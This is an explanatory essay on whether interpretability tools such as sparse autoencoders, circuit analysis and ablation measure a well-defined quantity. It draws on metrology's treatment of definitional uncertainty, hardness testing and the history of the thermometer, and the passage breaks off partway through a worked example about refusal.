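# Whether interpretability tools have a well-defined quantity to measure

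## What interpretability tools claim to find, and the measurement question

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by describing the computation inside it. Its tools take a trained network and return a description, such as a list of concepts that the network represents or a diagram of the parts responsible for some behaviour. Metrologists, who study measurement, know that a measurement can fail because nobody has specified precisely enough what to measure, and interpretability tools face the same difficulty. For example, a room may be warmer beside the stove than at the window, so "the temperature of the room" could mean several temperatures, and a more accurate thermometer can't settle which one is meant. The question for interpretability is whether phrases such as "the features of this model" or "the circuit for this task" refer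 to anything definite enough for a tool to be right or wrong about it.

### Activations, features and superposition

A neural network is a long calculation. Training sets its weights, the numbers that stay fixed from one input to the next, and each input then produces its own intermediate results, called activations. A transformer, the design behind current language models, keeps a list of d numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word), where d is often in the thousands. In each layer, attention heads and multilayer perceptrons add to the numbers in this list. Attention heads mainly carry information from one token to another, while multilayer perceptrons process each token's list separately. If d were 2, the activation at the word "blue" might be (3, 4), a point in a plane.

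A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. In the simplest case, a single neuron, meaning one number in a list of activations, represents the feature. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a neuron that responds strongly to the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the output towards or away from blue-related concepts when a researcher alters it. Many real neurons respond to more than one feature. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe one that responds to images of both cats and cars.

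Researchers therefore usually look for a direction in the space of activations, so no single coordinate needs a meaning of its own. A direction φ is also a list of d numbers, and the strength of the feature in an activation h is the projection φᵀh, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. For φ = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (3, 4), the strength is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5.

Definitions of a feature differ. Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure in activation space whose activity predicts and causally affects a concept's presence or expression. Bereska and Gavves define features without reference to concepts, as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. A direction that tracks and controls a model's refusals of harmful requests would meet the first definition but not the second if it turned out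 to be a sum of simpler parts. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) concede in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that satisfying formal definitions are elusive, although the most popular tools are meant to identify features.

One reason to expect messy neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. Bereska and Gavves explain it with a toy network from earlier work by Elhage and colleagues. The network takes five numbers x, one per feature, compresses them into two numbers h = Wx, and estimates the original five as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature thus becomes an arrow in a plane. Suppose the five arrows have equal length and are spaced 72 degrees apart. When one feature is on at strength 1, a suitable arrow length and a negative b let the network recover the input exactly,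 because b cancels the interference that reaches the neighbouring features. When features 1 and 3 are both on, their arrows add up to one that points exactly along feature 2, at about 0.62 of its length, so the network's output shows feature 2 faintly on and the other four off. Packing five features into two dimensions therefore works well only if features seldom occur together, and the toy network packs in more features as they become rarer.

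In the failed case, an observer can read both coordinates of h exactly, but "features 1 and 3 are on" fits them just as well as "feature 2 is on at strength 0.62". The experimenter supplied x to the toy network, so they can look up which description is correct. This check isn't possible for a language model because nobody supplied it with such a list of feature values.

Superposition remains unproven for large models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can have several meanings even when features do not outnumber neurons, and that the standard tools can return interpretable features even without superposition.

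### Sparse autoencoders, circuits and ablation

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the best-known tool for pulling superposed features apart. It is a small network with two halves. An encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z that consists mostly of zeros, and a decoder D rebuilds h by adding up directions from a learned list, the dictionary, each multiplied by its entry in z. Training minimises the average of

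‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

over many activations. The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction, the other penalises the total size of the entries in z, and the researcher chooses λ, which sets the exchange rate between them.

If the SAE in the toy case has a dictionary of exactly the right five arrows, both descriptions of the ambiguous activation rebuild it perfectly, but "1 and 3" has a penalty of 2 and "2 at strength 0.62" has a penalty of 0.62. Feature 2 therefore scores better on the training objective, even when the experimenter had switched on features 1 and 3. The preference for few and small entries comes from the method, and whether it leads to the correct answer depends on how the network's features behave. At scale, the reconstruction is also imperfect. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-4 in which researchers replaced activations with the output of an SAE that had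 16 million dictionary entries. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

A circuit is a part of a network's computation graph that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. Its nodes are components or features, and its edges show where information flows. The induction circuit is a small example. If "Anna Petrov" appears in a text and "Anna" appears again later, many language models predict "Petrov". Two attention heads can produce this behaviour. The first marks each token with the token before it. The second, working at the later "Anna", attends to a position marked "Anna" and copies the token there. A circuit diagram would show only these two heads and the link between them.

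Barez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of circuit research by the behaviour being explained. Some researchers specify a capability with a set of test prompts and look for the smallest group of components that reproduces the model's performance on them. Others trace how features combine to produce the model's answer to a single prompt. So "the circuit for repeating names" doesn't refer to anything until researchers choose a set of prompts.

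Ablation is the usual test of whether a component matters. The researcher replaces the component's activation with a reference value, runs the rest of the network and observes what changes. If ablating the copying head makes the model much less likely to predict "Petrov", the head was contributing to that prediction. The reference value might be zero, the component's average over many texts, or its value on another text, and the choice affects the result. Suppose the head adds 5 points to the score of "Petrov" on this text and 4 points on an average one. Ablating the head to zero lowers the score by 5 points, and ablating it to its average lowers the score by 1. Both figures are correct, so a report that "the head's importance is 5" is ambiguous unless it states the reference value.

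### The vocabulary of measurement

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body of eight international organisations, publishes the standard dictionary of measurement terms, the International Vocabulary of Metrology. In its third edition (VIM3), JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.3 measurand* defines the target of a measurement as the "quantity intended to be measured". The previous edition used the phrase "subject to measurement". JCGM changed the wording because an instrument may respond to something other than the quantity its user intends to measure. For example, a voltmeter that draws current lowers the voltage of the battery it is testing. Similarly, a steel rod measured at 23 °C differs in length from the same rod at 20 °C, and the length at 20 °C may be the measurand. In both cases the user can calculate a correction, provided that the intended quantity is clear.

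JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.11 true quantity value* defines a true value as a "quantity value consistent with the definition of a quantity", so a value is true only relative to a definition. According to a note to the entry, a quantity usually has a set of true values because definitions never contain every detail. If the definition of the rod's length omits the temperature, the length at 20 °C and the length at 23 °C are both true values. This leaves definitional uncertainty, which JCGM describes as "resulting from the finite amount of detail in the definition of a measurand". It is the practical minimum uncertainty in any measurement of that measurand, so reducing it takes a more detailed definition, not a finer ruler. Metrologists have developed fairly detailed methods for handling it.

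Validation has a narrower meaning in metrology than in everyday research use. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.44 verification* defines verification as objective evidence that an item fulfils specified requirements. For validation, JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.45 validation* adds the condition that the requirements "are adequate for an intended use". Its example is a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which a laboratory may also validate for human serum. A team that shows its SAE reconstructs activations to within a stated error has verified the SAE. To validate it for a use such as catching a model that conceals its plans, the team would also have to show that the error limit is adequate for that use.

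Some interpretability findings don't fit this vocabulary. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.1 measurement* excludes nominal properties, which sort things into kinds without ranking them, as blood group does. Whether a head belongs to a circuit is a nominal property. The strength of a feature and the drop in a score after ablation are quantities in the strict sense, while a list of features or a circuit diagram is a measurand only in an extended sense. Metrologists are moving toward covering nominal properties too. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the committee agreed to put a fourth edition of the vocabulary to a vote. The draft, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), has a new chapter on nominal properties and a substantially altered definition of true value.

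### Three ways the question could come out

Researchers can read every weight and activation in a neural network exactly, as often as they like and without disturbing them, which is not possible for the properties of a battery or a steel rod. Any remaining doubt is about how a tool describes these numbers. Given a trained network, a set of inputs and a phrase such as "the features of layer 10", the question is whether the phrase, with whatever definition its users attach to it, settles which descriptions are correct.

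Perhaps a network has its features whether or not anyone looks for them, as a rock has a mass. If so, interpretability tools can be better or worse at finding them.

The method may define the quantity it measures, as in hardness testing, where a hardness number is the result of pressing a specified tip into a metal with a specified force. A different test gives a different number, and neither approximates a true underlying hardness. The quantity in dictionary learning could likewise be defined as "the dictionary that minimises this objective on these activations with this λ".

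Or the definition in use may not yet specify a quantity to measure, because it leaves open choices that the answer depends on.

Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on a language model's activations over general text mostly lacked a good dictionary entry for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on text in chat format had one. If the network's features exist independently of the method, either the first dictionary missed a feature or the second contains a spurious one, and researchers can ask how large the error is and try to build a better SAE. If the method defines the target, each dictionary is right about its own quantity, and the conflict disappears once researchers state the training text along with the result, as engineers state which hardness test they ran. If "the features" has no fixed meaning yet, neither dictionary can be right or wrong, and no further experiment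 can settle the disagreement until somebody improves the definition.

How a tool's target is defined, if it is defined at all, matters most for negative results. Suppose an auditor searches a model for a feature that represents deceiving the user and finds none. If "feature" is defined independently of the method, the failed search is some evidence that the model has no such feature, and a better tool makes that evidence stronger. If the method itself defines what counts as a feature, the auditor has learned only that this dictionary of features has no such entry, and needs a separate argument to draw conclusions about the model's behavior. If "feature" has no clear definition, the auditor cannot say what is absent.

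Disagreement alone does not show which situation holds, because it can occur in all of them. Agreement does not settle the question either, since two SAEs with the same penalty may agree because of that penalty. The answer can also differ across the field. The drop in the score of "Petrov" on a stated set of prompts, after ablating a stated head to zero, is as well defined as any laboratory quantity (statisticians would call it an estimand), even if "the circuit" is not. The difference between a loose definition and an empty one is also a matter of degree. A definition that admits a few similar dictionaries leaves some definitional uncertainty, but it becomes practically useless if it admits every dictionary any method has produced.

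Researchers who expect an independent target can be called realists. Bereska and Gavves write that the field aims to uncover the representations a network has learned, even where these differ from human concepts. They compare features to cells, the basic units of an organism. The common phrase about carving a network "at its joints", which Sharkey and colleagues also use, likewise implies that the divisions exist before anyone looks for them. On this view, a tool may discover features that have no name in any human language, and it may be wrong even when the concepts it returns are neat and readable.

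The pragmatic position judges a description by what people can do with it. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals, such as controlling it more precisely. They add that even confused concepts can be useful. People who take this view can judge a dictionary by whether it helps someone monitor or alter a model, without deciding whether its entries are the network's own units. The same people can hold both positions. In the same review, Sharkey and colleagues also count it as a defect that the entries of an SAE depend on its training data, since researchers had hoped that the method would identify the fundamental units of a network's computation.

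## How measurement science treats incompletely defined quantities

Machined holes are never perfectly round, so the measured diameter of a hole depends on the instrument. *A Careful Consideration of the Calibration Concept* (Phillips, Estler and colleagues, 2001) compares three instruments. A micrometer measures the distance between two opposite points on the wall. A coordinate measuring machine touches the wall at many points, and its software fits a circle to them by least squares. A plug gauge, a cylinder of known size, shows the largest cylinder that fits inside. The three results differ, and better instruments would not make them agree, because each instrument measures a different quantity that the word "diameter" can refer to. Phillips and colleagues call this a methods divergence problem and attribute it to an incomplete definition of the measurand.

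Two interpretability tools may return different features for the same layer for the same reason that the micrometer and the plug gauge give different readings. Metrologists have worked out the consequences for their own instruments, though they still disagree about some of them.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect bore

Suppose a steel bore has a nominal diameter of 20 mm (all numbers here are invented), but the distance across it varies with direction, from 4 micrometres below 20 mm to 4 above. The drawing specifies only "diameter", so every value in that range fits the definition. If all these values are equally likely, the average squared deviation from the midpoint is a²/3, where a is half the width of the range, and the standard deviation is a/√3. The definitional part of the uncertainty is therefore 4/√3, or about 2.3 micrometres.

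Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. With an instrument whose own uncertainty is 1 micrometre, the total is √(2.3² + 1²) = 2.5 micrometres. An instrument with a tenth of that uncertainty reduces the total to √(2.3² + 0.1²) = 2.3 micrometres, a decrease of only about 8 per cent.

Taking more readings doesn't help either. Averaging over a hundred directions would fix the mean diameter very precisely, but the mean is only one of the quantities that "diameter" might refer to. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), known as the GUM, does, however, recommend measuring in several places to estimate how much of the uncertainty comes from the incomplete definition.

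That estimate is itself uncertain. If the bore is slightly elliptical and the machinist picks a direction at random, the readings bunch near the two extremes, and the standard deviation is 4/√2 = 2.8 instead of 2.3. Luca Mari, a measurement scientist who works on the VIM, asks more generally in *Definitional Uncertainty* (2016) whether anyone can reliably quantify the definitional part of the uncertainty, since it reflects information that is missing from the definition.

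Repeated readings can also fail to reveal the problem. Some lobed shapes, such as a British 50p coin, have the same width in every direction. A bore of that shape would give the same micrometer reading at every angle, but a round plug of that diameter wouldn't fit. A machinist with only a micrometer would have no sign that the bore's diameter was loosely defined.

### What a fuller definition buys

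Mari (2006) notes in *On the Measurand Definition* that some standards define the diameter of a bore as its largest inscribed diameter. This gives a single answer for any shape (19.996 mm if the invented bore is an ellipse). The definition still omits the temperature. Steel expands by roughly 11.5 millionths of its length per degree, so each degree widens the bore by about 0.23 micrometres. In a workshop that drifts by 3 degrees either side of 20 °C, the diameter varies by plus or minus 0.7 micrometres, or 0.4 as a standard deviation. Adding "at 20 °C" to the drawing removes this part of the uncertainty too, provided that the machinist measures the temperature and corrects for it well.

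| What the drawing specifies | Definitional part (µm) | Total with the 1 µm instrument | Total with the 0.1 µm instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Diameter" | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Largest inscribed cylinder | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Largest inscribed cylinder at 20 °C | close to 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The better instrument is worth using only in the last row, where the definition names a temperature and so requires a second measurement. Mari points out that the temperature then becomes a measurand as well, with influences of its own that somebody has to specify or ignore.

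A complete description of a quantity would need infinite information, so JCGM's *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM) bases the level of detail on the required accuracy. The definition of a one-metre steel bar's length should state the temperature and air pressure if the length is needed to within a micrometre, but neither matters if it is needed to within a millimetre. Whether a quantity is well defined therefore depends on how accurately someone needs to know it.

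The definition of a diameter can be made fuller in several ways. Mari asks why the diameter shouldn't be the average distance between opposite points, or even the difference between the largest and smallest distances. Anyone can invent new properties in this way. In his view, a definition's connection to other things people want to know keeps the choice from being arbitrary. If a piston has to pass through a cylinder, the useful definitions are those under which the piston goes through whenever the cylinder's inner diameter is larger than the piston's outer diameter. An engineer can test this by trying the piston. Experiment can therefore correct a definition chosen for its use, but it tests the link between the two diameters and the passage of the piston, and can't show that the chosen diameter was the real one.

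### One true value or several

JCGM's two main documents, the GUM and the VIM, differ on how to treat the uncertainty left by an incomplete definition. The GUM covers measurands that "can be characterized by an essentially unique value". It expects users to define the measurand in enough detail that any remaining spread is too small to matter, after which they can speak of "the" value. The VIM accepts a set of true values and treats definitional uncertainty as the minimum uncertainty a measurement can achieve. A note in its entry for *true quantity value* describes the GUM's approach as the special case in which definitional uncertainty is negligible compared with the rest. For the bore measured with the better instrument, definitional uncertainty is far from negligible, at 2.3 micrometres against 0.1 for the rest. A machinist who follows the GUM should therefore improve the drawing, while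 one who follows the VIM may report a range.

The contrast is often overstated. An annex to the GUM discusses a sheet of material whose thickness varies from place to place, under a definition that doesn't specify where to measure it. JCGM accepts that each place has its own "true" thickness consistent with the definition, and that this sets a minimum uncertainty which only a fuller definition can lower. Both documents recognise this minimum, but the GUM's users are meant to define the quantity fully enough to make it negligible before they measure.

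Mari nevertheless thinks that the two treatments mark a basic divide in the theory of measurement. Suppose a supplier measures the sheet with an ideal micrometer and gets x, and the customer does the same on arrival and gets y. On the older view, which went into the first edition of the VIM in 1984, the thickness has one true value, and an incomplete description affects only whether anyone can know it. Someone could save this view by defining the measurand as whatever quantity the instrument interacted with, given the state of the universe at that moment. Mari concedes that such a quantity would always have a true value, but information about it would be almost useless.

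His own thesis is that a measurand is defined rather than given. It is the quantity to which a person attributes the result, so whether the result is right depends partly on that person's intention. A result can therefore be uncertain in two ways, which he calls uncertainty of address and uncertainty of value. "The height of someone in this room is 1.80 m" gives an exact value but has a vague address, because it doesn't specify whose height it is. "Eran's height is between 1.75 and 1.85 m" identifies the person but gives only a range of values. Interpretability results can easily have the first problem. Even if a researcher computes a direction in activation space to seven decimal places, the address is still vague if nobody has specified which object "the feature" is.

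According to Mari, the supplier's x and the customer's y may both be right. He leaves open whether uncertainty of address should be included in the sum of squares with the other uncertainties or serve only as a lower limit. The choice hardly matters for the bore, since the total with the better instrument is 2.3 micrometres either way.

### The 2025 dispute over "doubt"

The disagreement became visible when JCGM set out to redefine measurement uncertainty. The VIM's third edition defines it as a parameter, a number such as a standard deviation that describes the spread of the values someone attributes to the measurand. In 2023 JCGM published a new introduction to the GUM that instead described uncertainty as "doubt about the true value of the measurand". The working groups for the GUM and the VIM then tried to agree on wording for the VIM's fourth edition. The minutes of JCGM's *27th Meeting*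 (2025) record slow progress and a fear that the VIM would lose credibility if the draft drew many negative comments.

In July 2025 the groups presented a joint proposal at a public webinar hosted by the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). More than 2,000 people took part, according to BIPM's *Webinar explores future definition of ‘measurement uncertainty’* (2025). The proposal kept "doubt" but referred only to "the value of the measurand". BIPM's *Background to the JCGM webinar on the definition of Measurement Uncertainty* explains that the groups dropped "true" because they considered it redundant, so the change did not abandon the idea of a single value.

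Walter Bich, who leads the GUM group, argued for the change at the webinar. He thinks that the old definition is tied too closely to the standard deviation, when modern measurements also need probability distributions and covariance matrices, and that laboratories could carry on as before under the new one. In *Measurement uncertainty* (2025), Bich concedes that requiring a unique value is controversial. He answers by citing a GUM clause. If a phenomenon can be represented only as a distribution, or depends on a parameter such as time, then the measurands are the quantities that describe the distribution or the dependence. For the bore, this would mean replacing "the diameter" with the diameter at each angle, or with the mean and the range, each of which has one value.

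Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025) replied in December in *What is measurement uncertainty?*. They object that doubt is a state of mind, whereas metrologists work with lists of standard deviations, and that the new wording shifts attention from a known measured value to a generally unknown true value. Their third objection, the most relevant to loose definitions, is that "the true value" makes sense only for a measurand with exactly one true value. The definition therefore fits only measurands with no definitional uncertainty, and most measurands in daily life have some. They think metrologists should develop mathematics for such cases instead of redefining the measurands to suit existing estimation theory. They would keep the old definition but replace "parameter" with the broader term "mathematical entity".

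Bich's answer works well for the bore because the diameter obviously depends on the angle. It is harder to apply when nobody knows all the ways in which a definition is loose. Replacing "the features of layer 10" with "the features at this dictionary size, on this training text" would help, but varying another choice might reveal that the new definition also covers more than one quantity. Mari and colleagues' approach lets researchers report a range before they know everything it depends on, but the range is only as reliable as the search used to find it, as the lobed bore shows.

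ISO/IEC put the draft fourth edition to a vote in April 2026. Its drafters avoid part of the argument by defining terms such as accuracy and error through reference values, which include true values, so that people with different views about truth can use the same terms. The draft keeps an entry for definitional uncertainty.

### Quantities defined by a procedure

A more drastic way to remove the looseness is to write the measurement procedure into the definition, as in hardness testing. On the Rockwell C scale, used for hardened steel, a machine presses a diamond cone with a rounded tip into the metal with a force of about 98 newtons and records the depth. It raises the force to about 1,471 newtons, holds it for a few seconds and returns it to 98. If the cone is now h millimetres deeper than the recorded depth, the hardness is 100 − h/0.002, so an extra depth of 0.08 mm gives a hardness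 of 60. The number reflects the metal's resistance to permanent deformation, its elastic recovery and how it stiffens as it deforms, in proportions that depend on the shape of the cone and the forces.

Standards bodies publish the permitted cone shapes, forces and holding times for hardness tests, with tolerances. National laboratories maintain machines that follow the procedure as closely as possible, and workshops use test blocks to check their own machines against these. The JCGM's GUM includes hardness among its worked examples, as a measurement "on a reference scale".

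A hardness measurement can still be inaccurate. A worn diamond or excessive force gives a wrong result, because following the procedure correctly would have given a different number, and a technician can find the fault by checking the diamond and the force separately. But specifying a procedure may not define the quantity completely. Phillips and colleagues observe that a material's local hardness often differs considerably from its average hardness, so readings from different places on the same part can disagree unless the definition specifies where to measure.

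The measured value of dietary fibre similarly depends on the method. In the classic laboratory method, a chemist digests a food sample with enzymes, adds alcohol, weighs what settles out, and subtracts the protein and ash. Codex Alimentarius, the international food standards body, calls such a method a "defining method" because the value it gives exists only in terms of the method. The older methods miss some of the starch that resists digestion and many short indigestible carbohydrates, which stay dissolved in the alcohol. Newer methods include both, so the measured fibre content of the same loaf can be higher.

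A change of procedure can therefore make new results incomparable with earlier ones. The United Kingdom used to recommend 18 grams of fibre a day, measured by a method that counted only certain polysaccharides. In 2015 the government's scientific advisers on nutrition recommended 30 grams, measured by a broader method. The old target would have been about 23 to 24 grams by that method, so the change of method accounts for roughly half of the apparent increase. Analysts can convert old figures by measuring the same samples both ways, but the conversion varies from food to food. The published tables that convert Rockwell numbers to other hardness scales likewise hold only for particular families of metals.

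If an SAE's training objective defines its dictionary, a training run that stops short of the objective's minimum has an error, even if the resulting dictionary is full of readable entries. Changing the penalty λ changes the quantity being measured, so any threshold an auditor set under the old λ needs a new justification.

### Operationalism and its cost

The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed treating every quantity in this way. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he argued that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations by which people apply it. On this view, length measured with rods and length measured by sighting with light are two different concepts. Physicists may use one word for both because the results agree where both methods work, but that agreement is an empirical finding that might not hold in a new range. Bridgman had practical reasons to worry about this,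 because he worked with pressures far beyond the reach of existing gauges.

For an operationalist, the bore's diameter has no definitional uncertainty. Mari explains that if the operation defines the measurand, different readings at different positions show that the bore has several diameters, not one incompletely defined diameter. There is then no reason to expect the readings to agree. Mari objects that hardly anyone sticks to this position. People give properties stable meanings that carry over between situations, and any single operation contributes only part of that meaning. The definition of the bore's diameter is incomplete because people keep using a geometrical model of a circle that the bore doesn't quite fit.

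Strict operationalism also makes it hard to describe progress. If each thermometer defines its own temperature, a new design can't be more accurate than an old one, since it measures something else. People who hold the opposite view, that temperature is independent of thermometers, have to explain how anyone could have checked whether the first thermometers measured it correctly.

### How temperature and thermometers settled together

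Reading temperature from a column of mercury requires knowing how mercury's volume depends on temperature. Finding that out requires measuring the temperature at each volume, which already takes a thermometer. This is an example of what philosophers call the coordination problem, in which a quantity and the procedure for measuring it each seem to presuppose the other. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, traces how physicists got past it.

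Temperature measurement began with the sense of touch and with tubes of air or liquid that showed warming and cooling without any numbers. Early users trusted these tubes because their readings mostly agreed with touch. Later, people used the tubes to correct touch, for instance when the same bowl of lukewarm water felt cool to a hand that had been in hot water and warm to a hand that had been in cold water.

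A numerical temperature scale needed fixed points, but the temperature of boiling water varied more than people had hoped. In the eighteenth century Jean-André De Luc carefully removed the air from water and heated it well above its normal boiling point before it boiled. The temperature of the steam above boiling water varied less, and in 1777 a committee of the Royal Society recommended using it instead. Observers could test whether a point was fixed without a calibrated thermometer, by checking whether the liquid column returned to the same height.

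Thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed between the fixed points. If makers mark 0 and 100 on each thermometer and divide the space between evenly, an alcohol thermometer reads about 44 and a water thermometer about 26 when a mercury one reads 50. At most one of these liquids can expand evenly with temperature. De Luc tried to find out which by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, assuming the mixture would be at 50. The mercury thermometer came closest. But the assumption holds only if water takes up the same amount of heat for each degree, and nobody could check that without a thermometer they already trusted.

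In the 1840s Victor Regnault tested thermometers without relying on theories of heat. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other, as they should if that type measures temperature. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when Regnault filled them with air at different densities, so he chose air. The test couldn't show that air thermometers were right, but it gave him a reason to reject mercury ones as a standard without knowing the true temperatures.

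William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature through the efficiency of an ideal heat engine, which does not depend on any particular substance. Nobody could build such an engine, so Thomson and James Joule measured how real gases change temperature when they expand through a porous plug, and used the results to calculate how far a gas thermometer departs from the new scale. They took these measurements with ordinary thermometers, and the apparent circularity did little harm because the corrections were small. An imperfect thermometer made only a small error in a small correction, and the corrected instrument could be used in the next round. Chang calls this repeated correction epistemic iteration.

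The history of thermometry shows that interpretability tools could have something to measure even if they conflict and their target is vaguely defined. Alcohol and mercury thermometers disagreed in 1750, but temperature was not an artefact of the liquid. Researchers can use Regnault's test before they have a theory of features, by varying things that shouldn't affect the result and rejecting methods whose results change. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a micrometer can give consistent readings in a lobed bore even though the bore isn't round.

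Chang's case is a success, but other quantities didn't become well defined in the same way. In the same decades, chemists and physicists tried to measure the total amount of heat in a body. Their estimates disagreed widely, and better experiments never reconciled them, because a body contains no definite amount of heat. In the thermodynamics that followed, heat is energy in transfer. Temperature lasted as a quantity because the expansion of gases, the behaviour of mixtures and the performance of engines all related it to other quantities, and any of these relations could have failed to hold. Engineers have refined hardness tests for more than a century and still use several scales.

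## Stating what an interpretability claim is about

Researchers have used "feature" and "circuit" in several senses, and a claim that is true in one sense can be false in another. The days of the week show how much these senses differ. Bereska and Gavves describe work by Engels and colleagues on language models that represent the seven days in a circle and use it to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Saturday. In an idealised version, Monday is at (1, 0) in a plane and each later day is 51.4 degrees further round, so adding two days means turning by about 103 degrees.

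### What "feature" can mean

The weekday feature of such a model could be any of these objects:

| Sense of "feature" | The weekday feature would be | A claim to have found it is false if |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One number in the activation | The number doesn't track the weekday |
| Direction | One line through the plane | The position along the line doesn't vary with the weekday |
| Subspace | The plane that contains the circle | Never, since every plane is a subspace |
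| Irreducible unit | The circle as a whole | The circle splits into simpler independent patterns |
| Human concept | "Day of the week", or each day separately | People can't put the pattern into words |
| Latent cause of the data | The day the writer had in mind | The activation follows something else, such as the last day mentioned |

A neuron is the easiest of these to identify, but a single coordinate has a special role only where the network processes coordinates separately, as ReLU does. Bereska and Gavves note that calling the coordinates neurons is meaningless where the architecture treats all directions alike.

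Directions avoid that problem, but the weekday plane contains many of them. A researcher who compares Wednesday with Saturday correctly finds a vertical line, while one who compares Monday with Thursday correctly finds a nearly horizontal one. Whether a direction exists can also depend on how the researcher defines the concept. Bereska and Gavves recount how researchers studied a network trained on the board game Othello. The researchers needed a non-linear method to read the board from the activations when they labelled the pieces "black" and "white", but a linear method was enough when they labelled them "own" and "opponent's".

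Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature as any subspace of the activations, meaning a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. The plane of the weekdays is then a feature, but so is a plane picked at random, so calling a subspace a feature can't be wrong. Joshi and colleagues accept this and treat whether a feature is meaningful as a separate empirical question, which can be answered wrongly.

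Irreducibility is more demanding. Engels and colleagues count a feature as reducible if it splits into independent patterns or is a mixture of patterns that never occur together. The circle doesn't split into its two coordinates, because they depend on each other. A day at 1 on the horizontal axis, for example, has to be at 0 on the vertical one. But a word names only one day, so a critic could call the circle a mixture of seven patterns. The definition needs a rule for such cases before it specifies what to measure.

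If features are defined as human concepts, what an interpretability tool is meant to measure depends on people's vocabulary. Bereska and Gavves prefer a definition that isn't limited to human concepts, because networks may rely on patterns that nobody can name, such as the imperceptible changes to an image that fool a classifier.

Researchers in causal representation learning try to recover the variables that generated a dataset, so their target lies outside the network. A dictionary could describe a network perfectly and still lack one of these variables if the network never learned it. Joshi and colleagues treat the variables as a way of stating which distinctions a method ought to recover, without insisting that they really exist.

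According to Joshi and colleagues, "feature" now mostly means an entry in an SAE's dictionary. An SAE could give each day of the week its own entry, which would make seven features where Engels and colleagues count one. Bereska and Gavves also define features as whatever an ideal network would assign to single neurons if it had enough of them. Under that definition, SAE entries would be estimates of features. Nobody has trained the ideal network. Two large networks with different random starting weights might assign their neurons differently, so the definition may not pick out a single list of features.

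Bereska and Gavves define a circuit as a subgraph made of features and the weights that connect them, so if "feature" is loosely defined, "circuit" is too. Researchers who define circuits in terms of attention heads avoid this problem, but they still have to say what the heads must do together to count as the circuit.

### Quantities, classifications and structures

Metrologists use the word "measurand" only for quantities, so not all of these objects qualify. While preparing its 2021 draft of the fourth edition of the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, the JCGM asked its member organisations whether measurement should also cover nominal properties. It received strong opinions on both sides and decided against the change for the time being. Interpretability tools return quantities, classifications and structures, and a loose definition affects each differently.

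The strength of a direction at one token is a quantity, and so is the effect of an ablation. If the definition of that effect omits the reference value, ablating the copying head that helps a model predict "Petrov" has two possible effects, and the result should be reported as "1 or 5". The average, 3, is not the effect for either reference value.

A feature's meaning is a classification. Suppose a dictionary entry is active on messages about parcels that arrived late, and a researcher has to choose between the labels "late deliveries" and "complaints". On 100 test messages, each label correctly predicts in 90 cases whether the entry is active. There is no midpoint between two labels, so a standard deviation makes no sense. The researcher can instead list the labels that pass the test and count the messages on which they disagree. If they disagree on 8, the entry's meaning is unsettled for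 those 8 messages and, for practical purposes, settled for the other 92.

A circuit is a structure. If two circuits of ten connections each pass the same test and have seven connections in common, the researcher can report that seven connections belong to both circuits and thirteen belong to at least one. The difference between those counts corresponds to the width of the range for the steel bore. When the passing circuits share no connections, the definition hasn't identified any part of the network.

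### Three quantities behind one phrase

Even a claim about a quantity can be ambiguous. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state an estimand, which is the quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it exactly. They also ask for an intervention class, the manipulations the claim covers, and an equivalence class, the set of explanations researchers can't distinguish using the evidence. An estimand is identifiable if every explanation that fits the evidence gives the same value for it.

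They sort estimands using a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs are association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (in this case, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from a lower rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one.

Their worked example is refusal. Let h be the activation at some layer and let y be 1 if the model refuses a prompt and 0 if it complies. Suppose a researcher reports that "this activation is responsible for refusal". The numbers below are invented.

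On the rung of association, the phrase means that h predicts y, or p(y | h) ≠ p(y). For example, the model might refuse 500 of 1,000 prompts overall, but 95 per cent of those on which h points strongly in a certain direction. Someone could then decode refusal from the layer, but the layer might not compute refusal, since earlier layers might detect a harmful topic and pass that information both to this layer and along a separate route that decides the answer.

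On the rung of intervention, the researcher replaces h with a fixed value h̃ on every prompt, runs the rest of the network, and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y). Pearl's "do" marks a value that someone has set rather than observed. If the separate route makes the decision, the two probabilities are the same, even though decoding accuracy is still 95 per cent. If refusals rise from 500 to 700, the intervention changes refusal on these prompts. Joshi and colleagues add that this would not show that h is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect carries over to new jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying.

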